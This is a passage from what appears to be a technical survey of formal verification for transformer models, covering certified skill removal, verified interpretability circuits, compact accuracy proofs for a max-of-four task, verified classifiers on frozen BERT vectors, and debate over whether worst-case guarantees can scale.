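Uddin and colleagues study skills with an exact definition, such as recognising whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks. They edit a trained network to remove one skill and keep another, then prove that the edit has this effect for every input in a region. Their largest model is a standard transformer with two layers, four heads and a width of 64, and they allow 448 input coordinates to vary. CROWN certifies that the removed skill stays absent within a radius of 0.0091, while an attack brings it back at 0.03. For the skill they keep, the two certified radii are 0.0079 and 0.0098, and attacks succeed at 0.05 and 0.1.

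These radii are far too small to cover replacing one token with another. The smallest such replacement moves the token's vector by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removal.

Uddin and colleagues also prove that a fixed procedure that only runs the edited network on finitely many inputs can't guarantee that a skill has been removed, because a network's output can always have a narrow bump between the tested points. One of their edited networks passed tests at 40,401 grid points, but a solver found the skill intact in a band 0.0006 wide. Ordinary training produced three similar cases among 160 small networks with four or five inputs. The theorem applies to continuous inputs. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so testing them all is possible in principle but not in practice.

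### Circuits and compact proofs

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour with a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce it. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Exact verification of the original attention was intractable, so Somani rebuilt the model with sparsemax. Removing all 25 layer normalisations through further training made its predictions slightly worse. Somani then replaced the circuit's attention head with a short program based on token identities and positions.

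The finished circuit has three connections. Exact arithmetic confirmed in 67 seconds that it chooses the right mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that each connection is necessary for half of them. It also keeps its choice if every coordinate of the final hidden vector moves by up to 0.01. That vector comes after all the attention layers, so this part of the proof needs only the linear formula

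$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\|u_1 - u_2\|_1},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the output vectors of the two marks. The guarantee covers neither other prompts nor the rest of the vocabulary. It also doesn't show that the full model relies on the circuit. Before Somani installed any program, removing the two attention heads first selected for the circuit still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct. For a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that matched the model on new prompts contained all 144 heads.

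Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of statement, a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers with one layer, one head and a width of 32 to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A convexity argument based on this structure shows that the model is right about a list whenever it is right about certain simpler lists with at most three distinct numbers. That shortens the proof enormously:

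| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 70.2% | 2 million |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. But the shortest proofs lose precision in much the same way as bound propagation, by assuming that small errors combine in the worst way. One matrix that determines the attention scores is almost exactly a product of two vectors, with a largest component about 620 times the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that produce it separately and made this worst-case assumption, the accuracy bound became useless.

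### A small classifier on a frozen model

Another option is to leave the transformer out of the proof and verify only a small classifier that takes its sentence vectors as input, as in the tests on robot and medical questions. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) did this in *ANTONIO* because BERT has about 110 million parameters, while the best verifier could handle networks with a few hundred thousand neurons.

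The size of the frozen model doesn't matter for such a proof, so the method would work with the largest language models. But the proof covers only what happens after the frozen model produces the vector. It doesn't limit how far a paraphrase can move the vector, and it no longer applies if the vector leaves the verified region.

### Will worst-case guarantees scale?

*BEAVER* calls sound verification of a language model's output distribution possible and practical. Somani expects progress to come from design and concludes that, at scale, researchers have to build systems they can verify. Gross and colleagues hope that understanding a model's algorithm will keep proofs short as models grow. Uddin and colleagues name a small pretrained language model as the next target for certified edits.

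In their survey of methods, Wang and colleagues rate bound propagation and solvers as inapplicable to large language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* rejects limiting a model's sensitivity everywhere, because such limits become more pessimistic with each layer and keep attention from focusing sharply on one token. Ataei's hardness results rule out a method that is fast and accurate for every possible attention head, though trained heads may be easier than the worst ones.

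Others doubt that the worst case is the right target. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical combination of errors instead of using the worst one. Their own models show why this might make sense. The attention head in these models gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number. If a similar head read nine 62s and one 63, it would put 72% of its attention on the 62s and probably give the wrong answer. It would then be impossible to prove that the model is right about every list, although fewer than one in $10^{17}$ random lists look like this.

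A guarantee for typical inputs is useful against accidental failures, where the inputs come from a known distribution, but it is much weaker against an attacker, who can search for the rare inputs it leaves out.
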